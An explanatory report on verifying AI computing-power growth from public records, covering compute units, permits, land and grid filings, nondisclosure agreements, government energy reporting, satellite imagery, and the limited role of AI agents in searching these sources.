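# Using AI agents and public records to verify the growth of AI computing power

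## What has to be verified, and what public records can show

Companies train and run AI models on specialized chips, which they install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers. Investors, power planners and people who live near the sites want to know how many of these chips exist and how fast the number is growing. Governments increasingly want to know too, because the computing power that a developer controls limits the models it can build. Most public figures come from the developers and their landlords, who have reasons to exaggerate to investors and to withhold information from rivals. Verification means checking such a figure against evidence that the claimant does not control. Much of that evidence is public, including building permits, utility filings, company accounts, and satellite images that anyone can buy.

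The records are scattered across county offices, state regulators and company websites, so much of the work is finding the right document. AI agents are well suited to this search. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search, document readers and image analysis.

### Units and a sense of scale

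In this field, "compute" means the processing capacity of AI chips, at one site or in total. Chips vary widely in speed, so researchers convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site full of newer chips can have far more H100e than chips.

Data centers also have two power figures that people often confuse. IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. Facility power is what the whole data center can draw, including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that runs the leading public database of AI data centers, estimates that the 96 sites it covers have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. The ratio of facility power to IT power, about 1.3 for these sites, is called the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness).

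Together, 100,000 H100 chips and the servers around them draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a gigawatt serves around a million American homes, so 130 MW would serve about 130,000.

Power is only a rough guide to compute. Epoch AI puts Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. The Texas site has more compute despite having less power because its chips perform more computation per watt. Both power figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. A "one-gigawatt data center" in a press release can therefore mean several different things, and a verifier has to establish which is meant before checking the claim.

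### Why buildings and chips became the target

AI chips are harder to duplicate and hide than trained models, which anyone with access can copy onto a few disks without changing anything outside the building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that such agreements largely rely on controlling hardware. Hardware is an appealing target partly because so few firms make it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

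The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. Rows of backup generators and a substation are also visible. All this equipment has become easier to spot as data centers have grown. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

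*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) argues for tracking chips from the factory through every resale, rather than watching buildings. It points out that a developer could spread a training run over many modest data centers, and that roughly 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW of capacity. Chip performance per watt was also improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so the same compute fits into an ever smaller space. This is a strong argument against relying on buildings to find hidden compute, but it applies much less to a gigawatt campus that its owner has already announced.

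Political interest has grown as companies have built more data centers. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Governments would struggle to agree on a pace without a way to check that the others were keeping to it.

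### Four claims that need different evidence

"Verifying compute" can mean checking at least four claims: that a known site is as large as its owner says, that total compute is growing at a stated rate, that no large undeclared site exists, and that a site is used for what its operator says. Evidence that settles one claim can be nearly useless for checking another.

**Size.** When the site is known, the checker usually has several kinds of evidence. Images show the number and type of cooling units. An air permit, which is official permission to run equipment that pollutes the air, normally gives the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. The local utility may have announced how much power it will supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that these sources go wrong in different ways. Permits describe plans, which go out of date, while a recent image shows what is there but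 leaves wide error bars on its capacity. Agreement between the two therefore makes an estimate more credible.

A permit application is not fully independent evidence because the developer writes it, but writing for a regulator rather than investors changes the incentive to exaggerate. Images don't rely on the developer's account. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rate them as less precise than an inspection but able to expose major gaps between declared and actual infrastructure.

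Size claims usually come with a date, which also needs checking. Press releases and commentators gave late 2025 as the start date for a data center in Vineland, New Jersey. The commercial tracking firm SynMax reports in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) that it flew a thermal drone over the site on March 9, 2026, and found that the data center was not yet operating.

Chip sales are the main evidence for how fast the world's AI computing power is growing, since checking a single site does little to test a claim about global growth. Manufacturers seldom publish exact sales numbers, so analysts estimate them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a world total that Epoch AI built from financial reports and analyst estimates. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You find that the computing power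 of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024.

A second way to estimate total AI compute is to add up the known sites. The sum depends on coverage, the share of all existing AI compute that a database of sites includes, and coverage changes as researchers find more sites. Epoch AI's database covered about 15 percent in November 2025, with 13 sites. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. A good part of the increase in the database's total over that year came from better searching, so treating the whole increase as growth in the world's compute would greatly overstate that growth.

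The growth rate also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 analysis in which, for the same stock of hardware, compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. The capacity to run agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips.

**Absence.** An undeclared site is a data center that its operator has not disclosed to the body doing the checking. Finding one large undeclared site disproves the claim that none exist. Confirming the claim is much harder, because finding nothing is only as informative as the search was thorough. Searchers can check images and electricity records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds suppliers of specialized data center components as a source, since their public statements and private paperwork could reveal a hidden site.

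Another approach is to account for the chips and see how many are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number would put a rough limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but the limit is high. If those chips are about as fast as an H100, a million of them would match the Stargate site in Abilene. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is.

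The strength of the claim depends on what counts as "large". Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, data centers become hard to distinguish from other air-conditioned commercial buildings.

A company might state that a site only serves existing customers, or that it trains no models above some agreed size. Outside evidence can do little to verify claims about how a site is used, because the chillers, generators and power lines look the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions from the public. An operator can also switch from one to the other without changing the building.

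Outsiders often cannot even establish who is using a data center. AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a given building is often secret. For example, Epoch AI's database entry for *Google Omaha*, a Google site in Nebraska, gives estimates of 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e, drawn from images, regulatory filings and chip data, but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

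Outsiders can still judge whether a stated purpose is plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulation, which should arouse suspicion. Such suspicion is a reason to ask for access, which is required by all the methods that could settle the matter: inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements inside the facility, and rerunning a sample of the declared work. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) had already made much the same distinction in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They separated unauthorized training from unauthorized data centers, and methods that need little or no access from methods that need the suspected country's consent. Public records belong almost entirely to the group that needs little or no access. They can support claims about the size, growth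 or absence of computing facilities, but they rarely show much about how those facilities are used.

### Who does the checking now

Epoch AI publishes its estimates and methods openly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is narrower. For it, a trained imagery analyst compared company announcements and permits with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis. The analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two are not entirely independent checks. The report includes an earlier objection from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power use of chips are all hard to determine from satellite images. The analyst concedes that images cannot show hardware indoors, but defends using them to track construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

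The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model that tracks 5,000 facilities around the world using property records, permits and power usage, according to *Data Centers 2026* (2026). The model covers about fifty times as many sites as Epoch AI does, but only customers can examine the figures.

Campaigners use many of the same records for other purposes. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's compute commitments that the company's carbon dioxide emissions could reach 32 million metric tons in 2028. Journalists report on the trackers and also supply them with leads. *The New York Times* first alerted Epoch AI to a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, argued that this work should be done in public because insiders have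 plenty of proprietary data that most other people lack.

### What the agents do and what people do

Suppose a researcher knows only that a certain company is building something large in a certain county. An agent might begin by searching local news and company pages for the name of the subsidiary that bought the land. It then opens the county's permit portal, searches for that name and a few likely spellings, and downloads the files it finds, some of which run to hundreds of pages. It extracts the street address, the number of buildings and the rating of each generator, and returns these figures with links to the pages they came from. If the portal has nothing, it tries the state's air regulator or the minutes of a council meeting. A person could do each step without difficulty, but the steps are slow and have to be repeated for every site.

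Current practice limits agents to roughly this role. Epoch AI often uses AI tools to find and search permit databases and to find company statements on the web, and does some manual searching where the tools fall short. People vet every figure in its database. Epoch AI has some evidence for keeping this human review. On November 17, 2026, it reported a trial of six AI models on real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it sets for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest on its index of AI capabilities.

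No one appears to have published a system that finds a site, estimates its compute and releases the result without human intervention. The closest is probably the "AI Analyst" in SynMax's commercial platform, *Vulcan*. A customer can ask it in plain English for, say, a dashboard of American data centers due to open in 2026 that flags likely delays, and can schedule the query to repeat. But it works on data that SynMax has already collected, and the only description of it comes from SynMax itself. Joshua Clymer published a working classifier for detecting data centers in imagery in 2025, so the Federation of American Scientists is a little too dismissive in calling such automated detection "primarily conceptual". Koopmanschap and Barten report that his classifier detected every facility above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size.

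A more ambitious proposal, circulated on an online forum as "AML for AI", is named after anti-money laundering, the monitoring banks do to spot criminal funds. It would link every public trace of AI infrastructure, such as shell companies, server imports, building permits, jumps in electricity and water use, job advertisements and satellite images. An odd import record means little by itself, but combined with a new substation and a burst of hiring, it might point to a hidden data center or training run. The proposal's author calls the idea very raw and took the list of possible data sources from a chatbot. One piece of it may already exist. To estimate how much compute Ukraine has, developers built a connector that lets AI models search the country's public procurement site.

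The comparison with banking is useful partly because of the differences it shows. Banks see their customers' transactions and must by law identify those customers and report suspicious activity. People searching public records can't see comparable information, and in most places utilities and chip dealers have no similar duty to report. An "AML for AI" built on open sources would have to rely on whatever information developers happened to leave in public records.

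## Finding sites and their owners in permits, filings and utility records

Developers disclose information about a site and its owner to several public bodies, in a rough order. In the United States, land purchases and requests for grid power usually come first, often before the public has heard of the project. Air permits follow, then building permits. If a listed company is involved, it may tell investors about the financing months later. An agent can search in a different order, starting with whichever record is free, online and detailed, which is often the air permit. It can then use the names and addresses in that record to find others.

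### Air, water and building permits

Air permits appear early because developers normally need one before they can install generators. In Texas they have to apply before construction begins. Besides the list of generators, Epoch AI often finds blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the street address and the owner's name in the application.

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator, updates a plain text file of permit registrations every Friday. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, a newsletter article promoting an AI search service, describes how the service's system filtered that file. The system kept power-generation permits outside the oil-producing Permian Basin, which left 340 entries from 85 companies. It then narrowed these to three companies that had little web presence and were in areas where data centers were already going up.

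Generator capacity can understate a site's size. Operators often buy enough generators to carry the whole data center at peak load, but many don't. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak load, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites. One likely reason is that a training run can restart from its last saved state, so an outage does less harm to an AI developer than to a bank. Gas turbines also need an air permit, whether they are the main supply or a standby, so an agent has to establish which they are before adding their output to the power from the grid.

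Water permits are most useful for sites that cool by evaporation. A permit document for Google's Omaha site lists a cooling capacity of 144,480 gallons per minute. An engineer can use that figure to work out how much heat the cooling towers remove. Air-cooled sites use far less water, so a small water permit doesn't show that a data center is small.

Building permits come later and typically give the floor area, the contractor and the date the city approved the work. In *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, uses city permits to date a project in New Albany, Ohio. Meta started putting up five tents for AI chips there between April and June 2026, each covering about 125,000 square feet. Cleanview notes that Meta's first five buildings there took two to three years and that the tents cut the time in half. An agent that predicted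 the tents' opening date from Meta's earlier pace would have been wrong by a year or more.

A finished building may be empty. *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, recounts a Bloomberg story about two data centers in Santa Clara, California, that stood complete but idle because the city's utility could not supply them with power. Other projects stop partway, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Permits for such a site can stay online unchanged, so an agent that reads only permits will keep reporting the original plan.

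### Land, tax and grid records

The first public trace of a project is often the deed or hearing agenda filed when an unknown company buys several hundred acres or asks the county to rezone farmland for industry. The federal government keeps similar records for its own land. The trade publication DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* lists 17 of the 35 as campuses and 13 as broader AI infrastructure. Many of these proposals may never be built, since applying for land commits a developer to very little.

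Tax agreements tend to be more informative, because officials who give up revenue want the developer's promises in writing. Epoch AI used one to study Goodnight, a data center that the developer Crusoe is building in Texas. The Texas Comptroller, the state's tax office, also publishes a list of data center projects that can include the operator's name. The sums in tax agreements are easy to misread, because one may be the minimum the developer must spend to keep its tax break and another the total it hopes to spend over decades.

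Developers ask for grid power long before they need it. The wait for a connection is 18 to 36 months, according to the Texas newsletter. Some requests become public through grid operators such as MISO, which covers much of the central United States. MISO reported new loads in 2024, many of them large data centers. State utility commissions have more detail in their dockets, the case files in which a utility seeks approval for a new substation, power plant or contract. The utility may black out the customer's name but leave the location and megawatts visible.

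Requests for power overstate what companies will build. A developer may ask several utilities to supply the same project and build wherever it gets the best answer, so an agent that adds up the requests counts that project several times. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires customers who want 75 MW or more to tell the utility about similar requests that could lead them to withdraw, but this information isn't public.

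Most of the other new state rules on large loads concern who pays. *Four Ways States Are Taking on the Data Center Machine* lists Ohio, Minnesota, Delaware, Oregon and Virginia among the states that have created new rate classes in response to data centers. WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation* (2026) covers a law meant to stop data centers from passing their costs on to other customers. These rules help a verifier only indirectly. A commission usually has to open a case to set a new rate, and the case file may contain load forecasts, but those forecasts tend to combine all large customers.

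Securities filings come later than most of these records, but they deserve more trust than press releases because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in them. They are most useful for smaller listed firms, for which a single campus is a large part of the business. Amazon or Google can spend billions on a site without naming it, because the amount is small relative to the company's total spending. The filings are hard to read. Phoebe Liu, a Forbes reporter quoted by GIJN, suggests asking a chatbot to explain difficult passages and then checking the explanations with an expert.

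### Linking the records of one project

These offices rarely use the same identification number for a project, so the agent has to decide which records describe the same one. The best place to start is the street address or, if a rural site doesn't have one yet, the parcel number or map coordinates.

Company names are harder to use. Michelle Ma, a Bloomberg reporter, told a conference of data journalists that Google does not buy land under its own name but registers limited liability companies (LLCs), often with names that sound environmental. One LLC may own the land while another applies for the permits. GIJN recommends the free register OpenCorporates for tracing an LLC to its ultimate owner. GIJN also suggests searching a land database such as Regrid for the mailing address in a corporate filing, which can bring up other land registered to the same address.

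Suppliers may disclose details about a site that its owner does not. Epoch AI's sources, for example, include a builder's account of its work on Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. If an air permit and a manufacturer's order announcement list the same unusual set of turbines, they probably refer to the same project.

The public tracker behind UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* joins county land parcels to state air permits, Irish planning files and the facility numbers that the US Environmental Protection Agency assigns. Every record links back to its source, so a reader can check the match. But the tracker uses Epoch AI's data as its baseline, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

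AI agents can also link records that don't belong together. Many unrelated companies share a mailing address because they use the same registration agent or rent boxes in the same office. Neighboring buildings can have different owners. While studying a Meta site in the New Albany business park, Epoch AI found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

#### A worked example: Helios in West Texas

One of the three companies in the Texas newsletter is an example of how much such a search can find. The article cites the state and securities records for each step.

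The search starts with air permit 179090, for 120 emergency diesel generators at 984 County Road 112 in Afton, Dickens County. State tax records show that the applicant, Galaxy Helios I LLC, registered on January 22, 2025, about two weeks before the permit's listed filing date of February 6. A company that new has no history to search, so the agent needs a document that connects it to a parent company.

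In a securities filing on August 15, 2025, the listed company Galaxy Digital reported a $1.4 billion loan facility for Galaxy Helios I LLC. The permit has the same full legal name, which is much stronger evidence of a connection than the word "Galaxy" alone would be.

The state's list of data center projects includes an entry, filed on November 7, 2025, for a building called HEL02. It lists the company as Galaxy Helios II LLC and the operator as CoreWeave. CoreWeave is a cloud company that rents AI chips to other firms, and the records in this example do not show which of those firms use Helios.

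The evidence linking the permit to the owner is convincing, but the newsletter's account of the site's size and timing is much weaker. It treats 120 generators as a sign of a gigawatt-scale load. If each generator produces 3 MW, a common size at data centers, the total is only 360 MW. The newsletter also reports 526 MW of contracted capacity and, by January 2026, more than 1.63 GW of approved grid power. The permit may cover only the first phase, or the site may have limited backup power, but we can't tell which from the number of generators.

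The 1.63 GW already includes an 830 MW approval from the grid operator, so an agent that found the two figures in separate documents might also count the same power twice.

Several dates in the article are wrong or inconsistent. It puts the permit filing in both January and February 2025. It describes "eleven months of silence" after the filing, although Galaxy announced the $1.4 billion loan about six months later. It also describes permit records from October 2024 to April 2026 as "six months" of data. These errors don't invalidate the link to Galaxy, but the newsletter's main selling point, that it finds projects before anyone announces them, depends on the dates.

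The newsletter also draws too strong a conclusion from another of its finds. The AI company Poolside announced a data center in Pecos County, Texas, in October 2025, but its fundraising then failed. On March 4, 2026, someone formed Poolside Lf Phase 2 Dc Ops LLC, using a rented mailbox in San Francisco as its address. Five days later, the LLC filed for a power-generation permit in Pecos County. It listed a contact address at Poolside's web domain, which makes its link to Poolside credible. The newsletter concludes that the project is alive and "regrouping". The filing shows that someone still wants to build, but it is not evidence that Poolside has found the money. Pecos County is also in the Permian Basin, which the system's filter was supposed to exclude.

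### Owners, tenants and nondisclosure agreements

As Helios shows, the landowner, the operator and the user of the chips can all be different companies. The user is the hardest to identify because it doesn't have to sign any public record. A developer may apply for permits before it has a tenant. AI Now Institute's *Transparency*, a policy guide from a research group critical of the industry, advises cities to demand the names of every company involved, including shell companies and financiers. It also acknowledges that a cloud operator sells services to many customers once the building opens.

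Many projects also go by a code name while the developer negotiates with local officials. Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers* gives the example of "Project Nova", which a resident might find on a zoning agenda where a search for Google or Meta would find nothing. An agent can search instead for the acreage, the megawatts or the LLC. According to GIJN, a web search for PDF files containing the project name often finds planning documents.

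Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) stop officials from saying who is behind a data center project. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found them in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reports that confidential agreements covered four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, and that some officials knew of projects more than a year before the public did. *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that local and state officials in Louisiana had signed NDAs. In Tucson, Arizona, Amazon and the developer Beale Infrastructure negotiated a $3.6 billion campus under NDAs for nearly two years, according to Noël's *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

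Developers may keep a planned site secret because a competitor could bid for the same land or power, and because publicity can complicate talks over tax incentives. The secrecy may be brief. Applied Digital, a data center company, told North Dakota lawmakers that its NDA for one project lasted about six weeks, while it decided whether the project was viable, and ended as permitting began.

NDAs mostly delay the discovery of a site, since an operator that wants to run its generators legally still has to apply for a permit. They are more effective at hiding the user, whose name may never appear in the permits. An agent can get around NDAs by watching records that are available even if local officials won't talk, such as deeds, company registrations and state air permits.

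#### Bills to ban the agreements

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against these nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) by August 21, 2026, but only Delaware's legislature had passed one, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). One Delaware proposal, *Senate Bill 312* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), went to a Senate committee on May 11. It would bar state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that keep information about data centers of 100 MW or more from the public.

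New Jersey's Senate passed a tougher bill on October 29. It also covers secrecy agreements with the people selling the land, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). Applicants would have to attest that they had made no such agreement, and local authorities could not approve a project that broke the rule.

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order on August 18 that stops agencies under his authority from entering NDAs with data center developers. The order leaves local governments free to sign them. A bill that would cover both state and local government cleared a state Senate committee around October 1, according to *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*. In March, a Minnesota House committee approved a bill to limit local governments' use of NDAs, according to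 the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*, but the bill was not law by late August.

Much of the dispute is about who should be punished for a violation. North Dakota's bill, which went to a special session in September, would let the state revoke a company's permit if a public official had agreed to an NDA with the company. Supporters argued that the existing open-records law has few consequences for violators. Governor Kelly Armstrong replied that the law already forbids such agreements and that it makes no sense to punish a company for an official's violation (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*).

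Microsoft has promised to stop using NDAs with local governments, which suggests that large developers can manage without them. Banning NDAs would let officials answer questions earlier and should make their correspondence easier to obtain. None of the bills described here clearly requires a developer to name the company that will rent the chips, so the bills would do little to identify users.

Some local governments demand more disclosure. Tucson now requires developers to release all documents about a data center 90 days before any public meeting on it. In Mooresville, North Carolina, commissioners refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it. Companies can still claim that the figures in a public record are trade secrets. In Oregon, a lawsuit sought on those grounds to keep a newspaper from learning how much water a Google data center used.

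### Power that utilities do not supply

Utility records cover the electricity a utility delivers through its meters. A growing number of data centers generate some or all of their own electricity, known as behind-the-meter power, mostly because they don't want to wait for a grid connection. Cleanview counted about 2 GW of behind-the-meter power in operation in mid-2026 and expected 3 GW by the end of the year and possibly 13 GW by the end of 2027. For comparison, the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a total facility power of 19.6 GW. An agent that relied on utility records would therefore miss little today, but could miss a great deal by the end of 2027 if Cleanview's forecast is right.

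Air permits close much of this gap because most of the new plants burn gas. The Texas file includes an application from Abilene DC 1 LLC for five turbines of 38 MW and five of 34.1 MW, about 360 MW in total, in the same county as OpenAI's Stargate site. The LLC dates from June 2024, about seven months before Stargate's public announcement. The permit is useful evidence of a large project, but it would be a poor guide to the site's eventual size, since Epoch AI now estimates the site's IT power at 824 MW.

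Researchers can also use permits to correct a company's account of its power sources. A Cleanview report quoted by GIJN found that public announcements for nearly every project it reviewed mentioned renewables, hydrogen or nuclear power, but the equipment being installed in 2025 and 2026 was almost entirely gas-fired.

The permit for a private power plant may not name the data center it serves. Meta's data center tents in New Albany will draw on two 200 MW off-grid plants that the energy company Williams is building under a ten-year deal. An agent that searched the permits only for Meta could miss 400 MW. A better approach is to search for large new generators near known sites and then look for the customer.

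Solar panels and batteries emit nothing, so they need no air permit to operate, but they take up enough land to be visible in satellite images. Operators can also run equipment without the required permits. Journalists found unpermitted gas turbines running at xAI's site in Southaven, Mississippi, near Memphis, which would not have appeared in the permit database. The AI Now Institute proposes that states review every data center of 20 MW or more, including those that never connect to the grid.

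### What governments collect

An agent would have much less to piece together if operators reported their power use to a public register. The European Union has come closest. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data center operators to report figures such as energy and water use. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that only 36 percent of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported. The European Commission considered 80 percent of the data accurate and reliable. If those data are spread evenly across the reporting sites, the Commission has reliable figures for fewer than three in ten eligible data centers.

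The Commission publishes only national totals, because Article 5 of the detailed rules it adopted in March 2024 requires it and the member states to keep all information about individual data centers confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed the article in nearly the same words. The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal. The reporters' sources said officials also fear that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. But reporting is already mandatory, so weak enforcement looks like the larger problem. Legal scholars told the reporters that the clause probably violates the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information.

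The Netherlands shows what a verifier could do with open data. Unusually, the Dutch authorities put operators' reports for 2024 on a public website, and the research group Leitmotiv analyzed them. About 160 data centers had to report and 104 did, according to Leitmotiv co-founder Christiaan van Veen, quoted in *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026). The reported electricity use totaled just under one terawatt-hour, about a fifth of the national statistics office's figure for Dutch data centers. Some of the difference may come from data centers too small to have to report, but many reports also left out essential figures. Of the 27 facilities that gave no electricity figure, 24 had American owners.

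The Dutch reports also show that a site's capacity is a poor measure of its power use. On average, the reporting data centers drew about a third of the power available to them, while AI sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent. An agent that applied the AI figure to ordinary data centers would greatly overestimate their consumption.

At the end of May 2026, the Commission was preparing revised rules that would give each data center a public label showing a few sustainability scores. Schmidt expected most of the other site-level data to stay secret, although 35 members of the European Parliament had asked for its release.

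The United States has no comparable national register, but the federal energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), is working toward a mandatory survey of data centers. In March, EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It planned to ask 196 companies about at least one data center each, so the pilots test the survey questions and are far from a full count. A second round was to add at least three more states. In a letter to two senators, EIA said the pilots would also ask about behind-the-meter generation, which could fill the gap in utility records.

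In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) announced EIA's plan for the mandatory survey. The agency was due to start developing it only after the pilots ended in late September, according to the Institute for Energy Research. Federal procedure also requires public notice and comment before the survey can begin, so an agent will have to work without national figures for some time.

*Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to require standardized reporting. It argues that poor data force grid operators into cautious and expensive planning. The reported data will be much more useful for verification if EIA publishes them site by site, because national totals would help test claims about overall growth but not claims about a particular data center.

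A New Jersey law signed in August requires data center operators to report to the state's utility regulator every six months. *Sherrill's weak data center reporting is barely better than Murphy's subsidy* (2026) lists what they must report, including total energy use, cooling and IT consumption, peak daily water use and backup power. Separate figures for cooling and IT would be useful to a verifier because permits rarely contain them. The article's main criticism is that the law does nothing to limit construction.

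For now, how much an agent can find in the United States depends heavily on the county. Some local governments post every permit as a searchable file, while others keep permits on paper in an office and release them only on request. GIJN quotes a reporter who relies on such requests to get officials' correspondence with builders, which agents can't simply download. An agent that finds nothing online should therefore report which offices it couldn't search, and a person may have to call them.

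Sites and their owners are even harder to trace in China. Local authorities and companies publish some investment approvals, environmental assessments and tender notices, which an agent that reads Chinese can search. But outsiders have little power to obtain documents that are not already online, and the state can keep a sensitive project out of the public record entirely. Epoch AI's database still consists mostly of American sites, even though it accepts smaller ones abroad to improve the balance. Epoch AI says that without permits it cannot predict a site's future as far ahead, especially before construction starts. After that, satellite images can make up for some of the missing records.

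## Confirming construction and operation from satellite and aerial images

To use a satellite image as evidence, an analyst or an image-reading AI model must recognize the data center, work out how far construction has progressed and judge whether the site is running.

### What a data center looks like from above

Data halls and warehouses are both very large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators are rectangular boxes without fans, lined up beside the building. An American substation looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. In China, the substation is often in a separate building with only the cables visible, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates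 may also put theirs indoors. A large building with trucks and loading areas around its edges and none of this equipment is probably a warehouse.

The analyst also has to identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. Each chiller at the Stargate site in Abilene, for example, has 24. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model returned 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake and report the figure with confidence, so its results also need to be checked against the size of the building.

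An image model that relies on spotting fans could miss some large AI data centers. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. A model could also make the opposite error by attributing a substation to the data hall next to it when the substation serves a factory down the road.

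Knowing what a company's other buildings look like helps researchers identify its data centers. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

### Resolution, price and timing

An image's resolution is the width of ground each pixel covers. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels and pass over most land about every five days. Google's site in Omaha has cooling-tower fans 5.5 meters across, each of which would be about half a pixel wide in a Sentinel-2 image, 11 pixels in a 50-centimeter commercial image and 18 in a 30-centimeter one.

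| Image source | Pixel size | What an analyst can see | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Land clearing, new roads, building outlines and roofs | Free | About every five days |
| Google Earth | Varies by place and date | Foundations, steel frames, roofs and often large equipment | Free | Irregular, mostly older images |
| Commercial satellites | 50 cm | Cooling towers, generators, gas turbines and substations | From about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer | From an archive or to order |
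| Commercial satellites | 30 cm or finer | The small fans on air-cooled chillers | Toward the upper end of that range | From an archive or to order |

A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At $1,000 an image, weekly pictures of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $5 million a year. It would be cheaper to have an agent monitor free images and buy a detailed one only when something changes. Clouds can still spoil a purchased image, which is a serious problem in rainy regions.

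Free satellite images can show when construction begins. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used Sentinel-2 images to measure vegetation greenness at large American sites over several years. Nineteen sites showed a detectable break in greenness when construction started, but only 14 showed a substantial loss of vegetation. The method presumably works less well on land that was already bare or paved.

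Campaigners are learning these techniques too. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* advertised a training session in February 2026 on an open-source toolkit for downloading and processing satellite images.

### Stages of construction and the Ajman case

The Federation of American Scientists breaks construction into eight stages: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. Commissioning, when engineers test the equipment and bring it into use, is the hardest to see from above. Foundations are worth photographing before the roof covers them because they can show where the rows of server racks will stand.

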